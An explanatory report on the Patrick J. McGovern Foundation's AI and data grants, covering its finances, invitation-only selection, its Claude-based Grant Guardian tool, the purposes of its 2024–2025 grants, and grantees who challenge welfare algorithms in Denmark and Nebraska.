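# The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's AI grants to civil society organizations

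## The foundation, its money and how it chooses grantees

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation is a private foundation in Boston with about $1.5 billion in assets. It funds organizations that use artificial intelligence (AI) and data for social purposes, or that try to influence how governments and companies use them. Most recipients are civil society organizations, which are groups outside government and business, such as charities, rights groups, nonprofit newsrooms and community associations. Some defend digital rights, such as privacy, free expression and equal treatment as they apply to digital systems. Some work for data justice, which means fairness in whom data systems count, classify, expose or serve, and in who controls the data. The foundation is separate from the similarly named John P. McGovern Foundation of Houston.

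### From magazine publishing to AI

Patrick J. McGovern (1937–2014) founded International Data Group (IDG), the publisher of *Computerworld*, *Macworld* and *PCWorld*. Ownership of IDG passed to the foundation after his death, and a Chinese buyer, China Oceanwide, completed its purchase of the company in March 2017. Before the sale, in June 2016, the foundation had only about $1 million in assets, according to its annual tax returns (Form 990-PF), which the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica lists on its page *The Patrick J Mcgovern Foundation Inc*. The foundation received $1.151 billion over the next twelve months and another $218 million the year after. It reported no new contributions in 2023 or 2024, so its grants now depend on its investments.

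The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's early giving went to neuroscience and information technology. In 2020 it appointed its first president, Vilas Dhar, a trustee who had founded two social-impact organizations, and announced that it would concentrate on AI and data science. The foundation said that it had an endowment of $1.2 billion, planned to give $60–65 million a year, and had made more than $280 million in grants since 2015. Most of those grants seem to have come in a single year, the year to June 2017, when the foundation reported $217 million in charitable disbursements on its Form 990-PF. That figure includes both grants and the foundation's own spending on charitable work.

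A merger with the Cloudera Foundation then brought in technical staff. Under an agreement of March 30, 2021, the Cloudera Foundation transferred its employees, a $9 million endowment and $3 million of existing grants, according to the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's announcement. The data-software company Cloudera had set up its foundation in 2017 to help nonprofits with data engineering, and the foundation had tested its approach with seven of them. The merged institution gave the team a new program, Data and Society, with the aim of serving up to 100 nonprofits. The staff mattered more than the money, which added little to a $1.5 billion endowment, because few private foundations employ engineers who can work on a grantee's data.

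### Assets, spending and the 5 percent rule

Charitable disbursements rose sharply after the change of strategy and then leveled off. ProPublica's figures, in millions of dollars, are below. The year 2020 has two returns because the foundation moved the end of its tax year from June to December.

| Tax year | Total assets at end | Charitable disbursements |
|---|---|---|
| Year to June 2020 | 1,274.9 | 28.5 |
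| July–December 2020 | 1,473.6 | 20.2 |
| 2021 | 1,660.7 | 43.1 |
| 2022 | 1,394.7 | 73.7 |
| 2023 | 1,476.6 | 73.7 |
| 2024 | 1,528.3 | 73.4 |

US law requires a private foundation to spend at least about 5 percent of its investment assets on charitable purposes each year. According to *Minimum investment return*, from the US tax authority (the IRS), the 5 percent applies to the market value of all assets that the foundation does not use for its charitable work, less any debt it took on to buy them. The Council on Foundations' *Calculating the Five Percent Payout* explains the adjustments. The foundation averages its asset values over twelve months, deducts 1.5 percent for cash it needs to operate, takes 5 percent of the rest, and subtracts the 1.39 percent tax it pays on investment income. Grants count toward the resulting "distributable amount", as do reasonable administrative expenses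 and the cost of the foundation's own charitable programs.

In 2024, for example, the foundation's opening and closing assets averaged $1,502 million. Deducting 1.5 percent leaves $1,480 million, and 5 percent of that is $74.0 million. Tax on the foundation's net investment income of $65.7 million would be about $0.9 million, which reduces the estimate to $73.1 million. The actual distributable amount, which is based on monthly asset values, was $73.8 million according to *The Patrick J Mcgovern Foundation Inc*, a profile that the grant-software company Grantable compiled from the returns. The foundation made $73.4 million in distributions that count toward the rule, about $370,000 less than the year's distributable amount.

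A gap of that size need not matter, because foundations have until the end of the following tax year to make up a shortfall before they owe a penalty of 30 percent of whatever is still missing. They can also carry an excess forward for five years, and in 2023 this foundation spent $3.3 million more than that year's distributable amount. Over 2022–2024 it distributed $220.8 million, barely more than the $219.1 million the law required. The 2020 plan was also close to the legal minimum, since $60–65 million is 5.0 to 5.4 percent of $1.2 billion. The growth in giving since then is therefore due in good part to the growth of the endowment.

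Payouts before 2022 look low by this measure, because $43.1 million is well below 5 percent of the assets the foundation held in 2021. The carryover rule may explain this. If the $217 million of 2017 counted in full, the excess would have been available for the next five tax years, the fifth of which was 2021. Disbursements rose to $73.7 million in 2022. This explanation is inferred from the dates and amounts, because the summary figures do not include the carryover schedule.

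### How the foundation selects grantees

On its *Contact Us* page, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation describes its decisions as the outcome of an "invitation-only, hypothesis-driven strategic process" and says staff cannot answer emails requesting meetings or money. The same notice was on its *Press Room* page in August 2026. "Invitation-only" means that a funder approaches the organizations it wants to support and takes no unsolicited proposals. The foundation does not explain "hypothesis-driven", but presumably staff form a view about where AI or data could make a difference and then look for organizations whose work would test it.

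How the foundation searches for grantees is harder to establish. The most detailed account is *Accelerating the Use of Data for Equality* (Juech and Japra, 2021), in which two members of the Cloudera team describe how they chose a small group of grantees shortly before the merger. They reviewed the field, identified close to 60 organizations working on racial equity and social justice, and interviewed those that were interested. They asked whether each project had a testable use for data, whether its size and staffing suited the help on offer, whether the organization as a whole was committed to using data, and whether the communities concerned were represented on the staff or involved in designing the work. They chose five organizations about ten weeks after the first contact. The account covers one short program at a predecessor institution, so the same questions may not apply to the larger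 grants.

The selection process includes a review of the candidate's finances. In addition to funding, grantees then receive advice from the foundation's own technical teams on data governance, AI model evaluation, risk assessment and organizational change. *As the World Races to Accelerate AI*, the foundation's annual announcement for 2025, describes this help. The announcement, published each December, gives the year's total and lists the grants with their purposes and amounts.

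The foundation also has not published which hypotheses guide a given year's grants, how it weighs an organization's record against the promise of its project, what financial results would disqualify an organization, how many candidates it considers and turns down, or how it decides on renewals. An organization that never receives an invitation cannot learn whether staff considered and rejected it or had never heard of it.

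The data accelerator was an exception because, for several years, any eligible nonprofit could ask to take part. The program gave nonprofits a short grant and technical help to try out an idea on their own data. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Data and Society Accelerator Program* (2021) set out the stages for a group of grantees working on climate and the environment. Nonprofits could send an expression of interest between July 30 and August 31, 2021. Staff checked these for "impact potential and technical fit", held exploratory and technical conversations with those that passed, and then invited full proposals. Decisions were due in November, with 10 to 12 projects to follow. Each nonprofit would get nine months of support, 40–50 hours of staff time, the use of a data-analysis platform and up to $100,000 for expenses.

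Later calls kept this sequence. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Data and Society Accelerator Program* (2022) describes a call for human rights groups that ran from August 23 to September 19, 2022. The foundation's *Call for Expressions of Interest* describes a parallel call for nonprofits that wanted to improve their data governance, meaning the roles, policies and security arrangements around their data. For the 2024 round, on climate and health, the foundation's *Accelerator Program* offered up to ten nonprofits a year of support and up to $125,000 each. Applications closed at the end of June 2023. OpenGrants' *Patrick J. McGovern Foundation Grant Funding*, a profile on a grant-search site, listed no open call in October 2026.

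The accelerator also spared applicants some of the work that open calls usually require, because a nonprofit wrote a full proposal only after staff had seen some prospect of funding it. But the awards were small, and even the largest was less than a third of the median grant in 2025, which was $400,000 according to OpenGrants.

### Grant Guardian

The financial review is the best-documented step, because the foundation built software for it and offers the software free to other funders. Staff used to copy figures from nonprofits' accounts into a spreadsheet. Nick Cain, the foundation's vice president of strategy and innovation, described the problems in *The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation standardizes grant evaluation with Claude*, a customer story from Anthropic, which makes the software's underlying AI model. He said that documents arrived in different formats, and that one employee might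 notice that a figure had a different cutoff date and adjust it with a rough calculation, while another might not.

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Grant Guardian* page explains how the replacement works. A user uploads a nonprofit's Form 990 (the tax return that charities file), balance sheets and income statements, audited or unaudited. A version of Claude, Anthropic's large language model, extracts the numbers, and the software enters them into ratios that the funder has chosen. The foundation gives three examples:

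- The current ratio is current assets divided by current liabilities, and indicates whether the organization can pay its bills as they fall due.
- The cash reserve ratio is unrestricted cash plus liquid investments, divided by average monthly expenses. It gives the number of months the organization could keep going without new income.
- The third ratio divides donor-restricted net assets by total net assets, which indicates how much of the organization's wealth it cannot use freely.

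Funders also set the weight of each measure and the threshold at which the software marks a result for review. Suppose a nonprofit has $300,000 in current assets and $400,000 in current liabilities, which gives it a current ratio of 0.75. A funder with a threshold of 1.0 would see a flag, while one that mostly supports young organizations and has set the threshold at 0.5 would not. The software also writes a summary with links to the passages it draws on.

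A person can override any number the model extracts and inspect the calculation behind each ratio. The foundation states that the tool makes no funding decisions or recommendations, and Cain told Anthropic that it was not meant to reduce a nonprofit to one score that "says yes or no". Flags still affect what a reader looks at, however, and a funder that kept a high threshold for every applicant would find more to question in small, new organizations, whatever the quality of their work. The foundation has not published the settings it uses for its own grants.

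Other funders adopted the tool quickly. The foundation released it in January 2025, and 189 philanthropies were using it by July 25, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Foundations Are Using AI to Vet Grantees* (2025). A grants manager at the GitLab Foundation told the newspaper that she could now finish five or six reports in a day, whereas before she had waited days for colleagues to answer her questions. She said a bad result might lead program officers to ask an applicant for more context but would not rule the applicant out. A manager at the United Way of Greater Philadelphia and Southern New Jersey, which had 100 existing grantees to review, estimated that each report took two or three minutes. The organization intended to publish a policy telling grantees about the software but had not yet done so. These satisfied users described the tool's speed and convenience, but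 they gave no measured error rate for the extraction, which is what one would most want to know about a language model that reads accounts.

### Closed and open selection

Closed selection is common. The National Center for Family Philanthropy's *Opening the Door* counted about 144,000 grantmakers in a leading database, only 32,000 of which said they accept applications. Pablo Eisenberg, a longtime critic of foundations, objected to the practice in 2015 in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Let's Require All Big Foundations to Let More Nonprofits Apply for Grants*. He wrote that the groups that get access are already large and established and have board members or friends who know foundation staff, while small groups, grassroots groups and those with controversial causes struggle to get a hearing. Barbara Chow, a foundation program director quoted in Inside Philanthropy's *From "Keep Out" to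 "Please Come in"* in 2019, likewise saw a reliance on relationships and social capital that many small nonprofits lack, including those with minority leaders. Candid's *Serving the public good by invitation only* warns that closed selection further isolates foundations, which already face little pressure from markets or voters.

How far these general criticisms of foundations apply to the McGovern Foundation depends on how its staff search for grantees, and the evidence from Juech and Japra is mixed. Their review found many organizations that had "previously not shown up on our radar", several of them only a few years old, so a funder can find groups outside its network if it looks for them. But the team had missed these groups even after talking with more than 300 nonprofits, and it came to suspect that its own minimum standards for data skills were excluding the nonprofits closest to the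 communities they serve. An open call would not by itself solve this problem, because a funder can apply the same standards to anyone who applies.

Funders have practical reasons for closed selection. The Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, notes that foundations with published guidelines still receive applications outside their scope, and that nonprofits spend a lot of time on full proposals that have no chance. It adds that some funders prefer to find organizations through their own research and build long relationships with them. Candid's *Invitation only closing the door to equity* criticizes closed selection but concedes that it sometimes makes sense, for instance in an initiative with a specific goal and timeframe.

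OpenGrants reports that the McGovern Foundation maintains a public database of its grants since July 2017, updates it weekly, and lets anyone sort the entries by amount, which is unusual for an invitation-only funder. Outsiders can therefore check what kinds of organizations receive money. The database does not help a group that wants to be considered, and because it leaves out candidates who received nothing, it cannot show whether the foundation's search overlooks people.

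By contrast, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, held an open call for its People-First AI Fund. According to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, nearly 3,000 organizations applied in 2025, and 208 of them shared $40.5 million that December. About 7 percent of applicants received grants, which averaged roughly $195,000. Some 2,800 organizations applied without success in that round, which is the kind of waste that defenders of closed selection object to.

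According to Grantable's *OpenAI A People-First AI Fund Grant*, even this open call accepted only US public charities with annual budgets under $10 million. It gave priority to those with budgets above $500,000 and required no experience with AI. The McGovern Foundation's 2025 grants, by contrast, support work in 13 countries, and the foundation mostly funds organizations that already have an AI or data project. The OpenAI Foundation committed another $50 million for 2026. Its *Committing to communities* widened eligibility to include certain community foundations and organizations that pass grants on to others. Opportunity Desk (2026) reports that individual awards can reach 10 percent of an organization's annual budget.

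The OpenAI Foundation's 208 grants were unrestricted, so recipients could spend them on rent or salaries, while the McGovern Foundation mainly makes project grants, which are for a stated purpose. Project grants suit a funder with hypotheses to test, but they leave the grantee less room to change its plans. Both foundations have funded CareMessage, a nonprofit that texts health information to low-income patients. It received $400,000 from the McGovern Foundation in 2025 for an AI product plan, and a share of the remaining $9.5 million of the OpenAI Foundation's first fund.

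## What the grant rounds show: totals, sizes and purposes

### Announced rounds, 2021–2026

In January 2021 the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation committed $40 million to data science and AI for the year. Its *Foundation commits $40M to advancing AI and data for good* (2021) described this as double its earlier spending in the field. Most of the money was to help nonprofits use AI and data in their existing work, and some was for groups working on data stewardship and AI ethics. The foundation paid $35.9 million in grants that year, according to tax-return figures that OpenGrants compiled. Timing may explain the shortfall, since a foundation can award a grant in one year and pay it in the next.

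The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation announced a round of grants on January 19, 2022. Its announcement, *Foundation awards $9.7M to democratize data and harness the power of AI*, lists 19 grants, the largest being $2 million to the United Nations Foundation for a project on access to data. Four grants totaling $2.15 million went to institutes at Stanford (two), Harvard and Oxford that study the ethics and social effects of technology. The 2025 list includes no such institutes, and its university grants mostly pay for medical tools and teaching.

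The foundation's grant payments rose to $65.9 million in 2022 and were almost unchanged in 2023, at $65.8 million. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How A.I. Could Solve Humanity’s Biggest Problems* (2024) reported that the foundation had earmarked over $66 million for AI in 2023, about the same as its total grant payments that year. "AI grants" in press reports therefore seems to mean all of the foundation's grants, including some that had little to do with AI. In 2022, for example, it gave $1.5 million to World Central Kitchen for relief work in Ukraine, according to tax data on the grant-search site GrantExec.

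The foundation announced grants totaling $73.5 million on December 17, 2024 and $75.8 million on December 16, 2025. It had not announced a 2026 total by December 5, 2026, but the dates of the last two announcements suggest that one may come within weeks. In October, OpenGrants found nineteen 2026 awards in the foundation's database, ranging from $30,000 to $750,000. There were 149 grants in 2025, so the foundation either makes most of its awards late in the year or is slow to post them.

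One of the 2026 awards is $250,000 for work on AI in courts and legal services. The money goes to Pathfinders, an initiative hosted by the NYU Center on International Cooperation, according to the center's *Patrick J. McGovern Foundation Grants $250,000 to the NYU Center*. Over six months, Pathfinders will write guidance for ministers and senior judges drafting policy on AI and justice, on which principles to consider and whom to involve. It will then help three national governments, which the center has not named, adapt the guidance and prepare pilot projects.

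### Why the headline totals exceed the listed grants

The grants listed in the 2025 announcement add up to $63.4 million, $12.4 million less than the headline total. The 2024 list adds up to $62.2 million, $11.3 million less than that year's headline total. The 2024 tax return accounts for nearly all of the 2024 gap.

The return shows $66.2 million in grants, about $4 million more than the list. Most of the difference comes from three payments of $1.1 million each, two to Fidelity Charitable and one to the Boston Foundation. Grantable shows all three among the year's ten largest, but none is in the announcement. Both organizations manage donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor can recommend gifts to other charities over time. GrantExec describes similar payments in 2022 only as support for the work of public charities, so the final recipients are unknown. Fidelity Charitable has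 received $21.7 million from the foundation in all, according to Impala, another company that compiles tax returns.

The rest of the gap is probably the foundation's own costs. Its charitable disbursements, which include such costs, were $73.4 million in 2024, according to ProPublica. Subtracting the grants leaves $7.2 million for costs such as the technical staff who advise grantees. The announced $73.5 million nearly equals the disbursements, so it seems to be the foundation's whole charitable budget. This is an inference from the amounts, because the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Redefining AI Innovation With Social Purpose* (2024) calls the total "charitable contributions" and does not break it down.

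The 2025 headline figure probably has the same explanation, but ProPublica does not yet have that year's return. The foundation's wording was also more confusing in 2025, when it announced $75.8 million in "charitable spend across 149 grants". Devex's *McGovern Foundation’s AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025) therefore reported more than $75 million in AI grantmaking. $63.4 million is the better figure for money that outside organizations received for a published purpose.

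### The $500 million total

The 2025 announcement also cites "$500 million in grants over the past decade" to support its claim that the foundation is among the largest funders of AI for public purposes. A large part of that sum was unrelated to the AI strategy. The foundation's charitable disbursements from mid-2014 to mid-2020, before it announced the strategy, totaled $281.8 million.

Three quarters of that money was a single grant of $213.2 million in the year to June 2017, according to GrantExec. The recipient must have been the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), because Impala puts MIT's total from the foundation at $236 million, or 45 percent of all its giving, far more than any other grantee received. The grant was probably for brain research. MIT News' *Patrick J. McGovern, Jr., Lore Harp McGovern commit $350 million to MIT* reported in 2000 that McGovern and his wife would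 give the $350 million over 20 years to create a brain research institute. The foundation's public database starts just after the tax year of the large grant, so totals calculated from it leave the grant out.

The foundation made $284 million in charitable disbursements from July 2020 to the end of 2024. Adding the headline figure for 2025 brings the total since the change of strategy to about $360 million, including the foundation's own costs. The $500 million figure therefore overstates spending on AI and data, though it is less than everything the foundation has spent, which is about $640 million by the same method.

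The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *About President Vilas S. Dhar* credits Dhar's leadership with more than $500 million in "commitments". The tax returns show that the foundation has paid out far less than that since Dhar became president, though commitments can include money promised for later years.

### Grant sizes

The two lists have the same number of entries and the same median grant, which is the middle amount when all grants are ranked by size. The "middle half" below is the range of grant sizes after excluding the smallest and largest quarters of the grants.

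| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants listed | 149 | 149 |
| Sum of listed grants | $62.2 million | $63.4 million |
| Median | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Middle half | $250,000–500,000 | $250,000–600,000 |
| Smallest and largest | $45,000 and $1.5 million | $50,000 and $1.25 million |
| Grants of $1 million or more | 8, worth $9.75 million | 5, worth $5.25 million |

The foundation moved some money from its largest grants to the upper middle of the range. In 2024 it gave $1.5 million each to UNESCO, Conservation International and the World Resources Institute. In 2025 only the Aspen Institute received more than $1 million, while the Council on Foreign Relations, Climate Policy Radar, the World Resources Institute and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies received exactly $1 million each. OpenGrants lists several grants of $2 million in 2021 and 2022, so the largest awards were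 already shrinking before 2025. The smallest entry for 2024 was an unusual $45,000 payment to a video company for films about the foundation and two of its grantees.

The Aspen Institute received $1.25 million in both years to improve public understanding and policy debate about AI. Vivian Schiller, who founded and ran its technology program, Aspen Digital, is now the foundation's chief executive, according to the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Our Team*. Both grants seem to predate her move, since the December 2025 announcement still quoted her as head of Aspen Digital. The move still shows how close an invitation-only funder can be to its largest grantees.

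Two thirds of the foundation's 2025 grant money went to organizations that were also on its 2024 list. These organizations received 88 of the 149 grants, averaging about $481,000, compared with $346,000 for the other 61. Impala's figures for all years also show larger amounts for returning grantees, with a median of about $220,000 for a grantee's first year and $300,000 for its second. A funder may reasonably start small and give more once a project has worked.

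Fewer grants were open to newcomers than the list suggests. Some of the 61 organizations had received money before 2024. MuckRock, a nonprofit that helps journalists obtain government records, shared a grant with New York University in the 2022 round. Some of the 88 grants also look like installments of one longer grant. Conservation X Labs, for example, received $131,667 in 2024 and $122,500 in 2025 for the same project, which uses AI and satellite data to find bark beetle attacks on giant sequoias.

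### What the 2025 grants pay for

The announcement states a purpose for each grant but does not group the grants by purpose. The table below counts each grant once, by its stated purpose, or by the grantee's field where the purpose is unclear. Grants to influence AI policy, examine the risks of AI or support human rights work count as rights and governance, even when they concern a field such as health. Support for newsrooms and journalists, including training, counts as journalism. Teaching anyone else about AI or related skills counts as AI literacy.

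| Purpose | Grants | Total ($ million) | Share of money | Median grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate and environment | 25 | 12.8 | 20% | $600,000 |
| Rights and governance | 27 | 11.9 | 19% | $350,000 |
| AI literacy and training | 26 | 8.7 | 14% | $375,000 |
| Journalism | 20 | 8.7 | 14% | $400,000 |
| Health | 19 | 8.4 | 13% | $500,000 |
| Other | 32 | 13.0 | 21% | $400,000 |

Another reader would classify some grants differently. The Aspen Institute's grant is the most important case because its stated purpose includes both public understanding and policy. Moving it to AI literacy would lower the rights and governance total to $10.6 million and raise the literacy total to $9.9 million.

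Climate grants are the largest on average, and many pay for data that others can use. Open Climate Fix received $900,000 to forecast renewable energy for India's electricity grids, and the Rocky Mountain Institute received $600,000 for a public dataset on the ownership and emissions of oil and gas assets. The Environmental Policy Innovation Center received $650,000, partly to restore access to US government climate data.

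The health grants mostly support tools for clinics with few staff or supplies. Jhpiego, a health nonprofit, received $700,000 to extend the use in Nigeria of a machine-learning tool that scores the risk of patients with HIV. QED Foundation received $280,000 for models that forecast stocks of HIV medicines and other supplies and detect anomalies.

The journalism grants support both reporting and the business side of newsrooms. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists and the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project each received $600,000 for platforms that reporters use in investigations. News Revenue Hub received $500,000 for software that forecasts income for nonprofit publishers.

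Grants for AI literacy range from $600,000 to Generation, to improve AI training for particular occupations, to $52,500 to MakerGhat, to try out a program in one district. The "other" group is the most varied. It includes $850,000 to Recidiviz for AI tools in state prison and parole systems, $720,000 to the World Bank for an early-warning system for food crises, and $400,000 to mRelief to help people get food benefits in the United States. It also includes some of the projects for community-controlled technology, because they serve many purposes.

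Almost a fifth of the money goes to rights and governance, and the three largest grants make up more than a quarter of that. They went to the Aspen Institute, the Council on Foreign Relations and the UN office, none of which is a grassroots group. The Council on Foreign Relations is to give policymakers "foresight tools", and the UN office is to plan AI centers meant to narrow the gap between countries. Most of the rights groups that contest particular uses of AI received much less.

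Three of the 27 grants in this category pay for using AI in human rights work, for instance to search court decisions. The other 24, worth $10.7 million or 17 percent of the 2025 total, address AI's rules, its risks or the public debate over it. AI literacy grants make up another 14 percent. The remaining 99 grants, worth $44.1 million, mostly pay for building or using AI and data tools. Most of the foundation's money therefore helps organizations use AI, although it presents its grants as a way to give communities power over AI.

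The grants' stated purposes emphasized AI more in 2025 than in 2024. About 128 of the 149 purposes in 2025 mention AI, machine learning or a language or foundation model, compared with about 95 in 2024. The 2024 list included more grants for other causes, including emergency relief in Gaza and the West Bank ($250,000 to Oxfam America) and healthier food in corner shops ($500,000 to George Washington University).

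Part of the increase may be relabeling, however. Room to Read, which runs literacy programs for children, received $750,000 in each year, for "enhanced technology and data integration" in 2024 and "AI-enabled teacher coaching and data systems" in 2025. The Nature Conservancy also received $750,000 in each year for electronic monitoring, which the foundation described as "AI-enabled" only in 2025. The projects may have adopted AI between the two grants, or the foundation may have started to mention AI they were already using.

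### AI safety research

Neither list includes technical alignment research as a purpose. Such research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, and to detect when they don't. The closest entry is a grant of $400,000 a year to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, to "evaluate and mitigate potential risks" from the advance of large language models. The grant's stated method is cooperation across sectors, which suggests policy work more than experiments on models.

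Other grants deal with the safety of particular products. In 2025 Common Sense Media received $500,000 for work that includes risk assessments of AI systems for young people, and Thorn received $400,000 for safeguards against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Audere received $750,000 for tools that test health applications built on language models. These projects focus on known harms to specific groups, whereas much alignment research concerns the behavior of more capable systems in general.

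The omission fits Dhar's public views. In a January 2024 interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Dhar criticized "the existential risk crowd", people who warn that AI could threaten humanity's survival, as "often very self-interested". Dhar associated them with Open Philanthropy, a large funder of research on such risks, and complained that they had taken over the public conversation. Dhar thought a middle course was missing, in which public and charitable money funds AI products that improve people's lives. Dhar did not say that the foundation turns down alignment research. But a funder with these views would have little reason to seek it out, and because the foundation makes grants by invitation only, alignment researchers cannot make their case by applying.

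## Grants to groups that contest harmful uses of AI

The foundation funds work on the harms of AI systems already in use, although neither list includes alignment research. In 2025, nine of its grants, totaling $3.3 million, went to groups that investigate such systems, challenge them in court or work on the rules for them. Much of the best-documented work concerns welfare, where governments use algorithms to decide how much help people get or whom to investigate for fraud.

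### Amnesty International

Amnesty International received $750,000 in 2024 for its Algorithmic Accountability Lab, to help civil society evaluate AI systems and seek accountability for the harm they do. In 2025 it received another $750,000 for its Automated State program and the launch of a global AI advocacy strategy. The Lab is a team of seven, according to *How We Did It*, Amnesty's account of an investigation in Denmark, published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network. The foundation's grants are large for a team of that size, but Amnesty has other funders for its technology work. Luminate's *Amnesty International* lists a 2024 commitment of $350,000 over 34 months to Amnesty Tech, the program that includes the Lab.

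Amnesty International's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit* (2025) explains how to investigate a government algorithm. Researchers first find out which agencies use one, what information is public, whether the system seems to hurt people, and whether a local group is already working on it. They then file freedom of information requests and interview people whom the system has affected. The tests they can run depend on what the agency releases:

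- With the code, the trained model and the data, researchers can run the system themselves and compare its results for different groups. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained all of this for a welfare algorithm in Rotterdam.
- With the code but not the data, they can rebuild the model and run it on public population statistics or invented claimants, to see which characteristics raise a person's score. Lighthouse Reports did this for the French family benefits agency.
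- With neither, they can ask how often the system flagged people in each group and how often it was right. They also need a comparison group, such as claimants whom the agency chose at random. An investigation of Sweden's social insurance agency used this method.

An agency needs a comparison group to tell whether its algorithm works better than chance. If it checks only the people the algorithm flags, it doesn't learn how many of the others were overpaid.

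The toolkit also describes three statistical tests of fairness. Demographic parity means the system flags the same share of people in each group. Predictive parity means the same share of its flags is correct in each group. Equal false positive rates mean the system flags the same share of the people in each group who did nothing wrong.

A system can pass one fairness test and fail another. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 claimants each, and the agency has overpaid 100 people in A and 50 in B. The system flags 100 people in A, 50 of them correctly, and 50 people in B, 25 of them correctly. Half of its flags are correct in each group, so it has predictive parity. But it wrongly flags 50 of the 900 correctly paid claimants in A (5.6 percent) and only 25 of the 950 in B (2.6 percent). The agency could truthfully call the system equally accurate for both groups, even though innocent people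 in A are about twice as likely to face an investigation.

Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* examines the fraud-detection algorithms of the Danish welfare agency, Udbetaling Danmark (UDK). The research ran from May 2022 to April 2024 and began with existing studies and documents that Lighthouse Reports had shared. Amnesty held 34 interviews with officials, members of parliament, academics, journalists and people affected by the system. It also held two focus groups with a disability organization and spoke to six women who had come to Denmark as refugees. Amnesty could not test the algorithms itself. UDK released redacted descriptions of some of them but refused a joint audit. It said that it had no demographic data on the people its algorithms had scored, and that it overwrites its records of high-risk cases.

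The documents still showed what information the algorithms use. UDK uses one called Really Single to predict whether people who claim benefits as single are actually single. Its inputs include "unusual" or "atypical" living arrangements, which Danish law does not clearly define. Based on the documents' estimates of each input's effect, the inputs about housing and residence seemed to have a lot of influence on the result. Amnesty concluded that the algorithm was likely to single out people with more than two children, older people who live with others, and multigenerational households, which are common among migrants.

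Another algorithm, Model Abroad, scores people's ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. Computer Weekly reported that the agency prioritizes investigating people with medium or strong ties. UDK told Amnesty that using citizenship in its algorithms does not count as processing sensitive personal information.

The evidence of unequal treatment is stronger for Model Abroad because it directly measures foreign ties. For Really Single, Amnesty showed how the model could plausibly lead to discrimination, but could not show how many more migrants the system flagged or how often it was wrong about them. UDK defended its secrecy by arguing that fraudsters could exploit details of the models. That argument would not apply to statistics on outcomes, which the agency says it does not have.

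Amnesty names no funder in its account of the Danish research, and the 2024 grant could have paid for only the last few months of that work. The toolkit is a better match for the grant, because Amnesty wrote it for other civil society organizations, journalists and community groups. In the toolkit's closing acknowledgment, Amnesty thanks an expert reviewer but does not mention the foundation.

Amnesty's work often overlaps with that of journalists and local groups, so its own effect is hard to isolate. In France it joined a coalition led by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, which asked the country's highest administrative court to order the family benefits algorithm withdrawn. In Sweden, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* exposed a welfare agency system that disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds and people on low incomes. The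 data protection authority then opened an investigation, and the agency shut the system down. Amnesty did more of the original research in the United Kingdom, where its two reports on the benefits system drew on 782 interviews with claimants and advisers, according to JURIST's *UK use of AI in digital welfare system sparks human rights concerns*.

### TechTonic Justice

TechTonic Justice helps legal aid lawyers and low-income communities in the United States challenge harmful uses of AI. The foundation gave it $100,000 in 2024 and $250,000 in 2025, both times to help these communities and their advocates "influence decisions about AI use in high-impact areas". TechTonic Justice's founder, the lawyer Kevin De Liban, had successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that set home-care benefits under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes (Axios, *States are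 embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, 2026). Tech Policy Press reported that the algorithm had cut care hours for nearly half of the people in the home-care program.

TechTonic Justice's *Inescapable AI* estimates that AI decides some basic aspect of life for essentially all 92 million low-income people in the United States. The group defines AI broadly enough to include much older kinds of automation. The 92 million figure is the number of people with incomes below twice the federal poverty line, so it indicates how many people these systems reach, not how many they harm.

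A lawsuit in Nebraska shows the kind of harm the group means. In 2025 the state's Department of Health and Human Services began using an assessment called interRAI to set funding levels for people with developmental disabilities. It then cut the annual budget of Nicholas Bessey, who relies on Medicaid services to live outside an institution, from about $194,000 to $126,000. His condition had not improved, according to the National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State*. His sister and guardian, Angela Bessey, said he had received the high level of care for 14 years.

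Legal Aid of Nebraska's *First Amended Petition for Review of an Administrative Agency Decision* (2026) describes her attempt to challenge the cut. The department's notice listed her brother's funding level as "Intermediate", stated that it had not changed, and gave no dollar amount. At a hearing in January 2026, she pointed to wrong answers in the assessment, including some about his health conditions, medications and need for help with meals. The department upheld the cut because she had not shown that correcting the answers would change his funding. According to the petition, she had no way to show this because the department refused to identify the factors behind its decision.

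Her lawyers argue that the secrecy violates the constitutional right to due process. They also cite Nebraska law, which requires an "objective assessment process" for funding and requires public hearings before an agency adopts new rules. They want the court to restore the budget and stop the state from using the current process until it publishes lawful standards. These arguments do not depend on whether interRAI counts as AI. Elizabeth Edwards of the National Health Law Program said the state has the same duties "whether decisions are made through sophisticated software or a pen and paper".

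The new system had mixed effects. Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* reported that nearly 600 people had their funding levels cut. But the state introduced interRAI while working to clear a decades-old backlog of service requests, and 717 more people have gained access to home and community-based services since then. The lawyers have asked the court to protect people whose funding rose under interRAI, so a victory need not reduce their funding.

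TechTonic Justice's part in the case is unclear. The petition, filed in March, opens with the names of three lawyers, all from Legal Aid of Nebraska. Legal Aid's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State* (2026), dated May 8, lists TechTonic Justice among three organizations that had joined Legal Aid. The announcement does not credit the foundation or any other funder.

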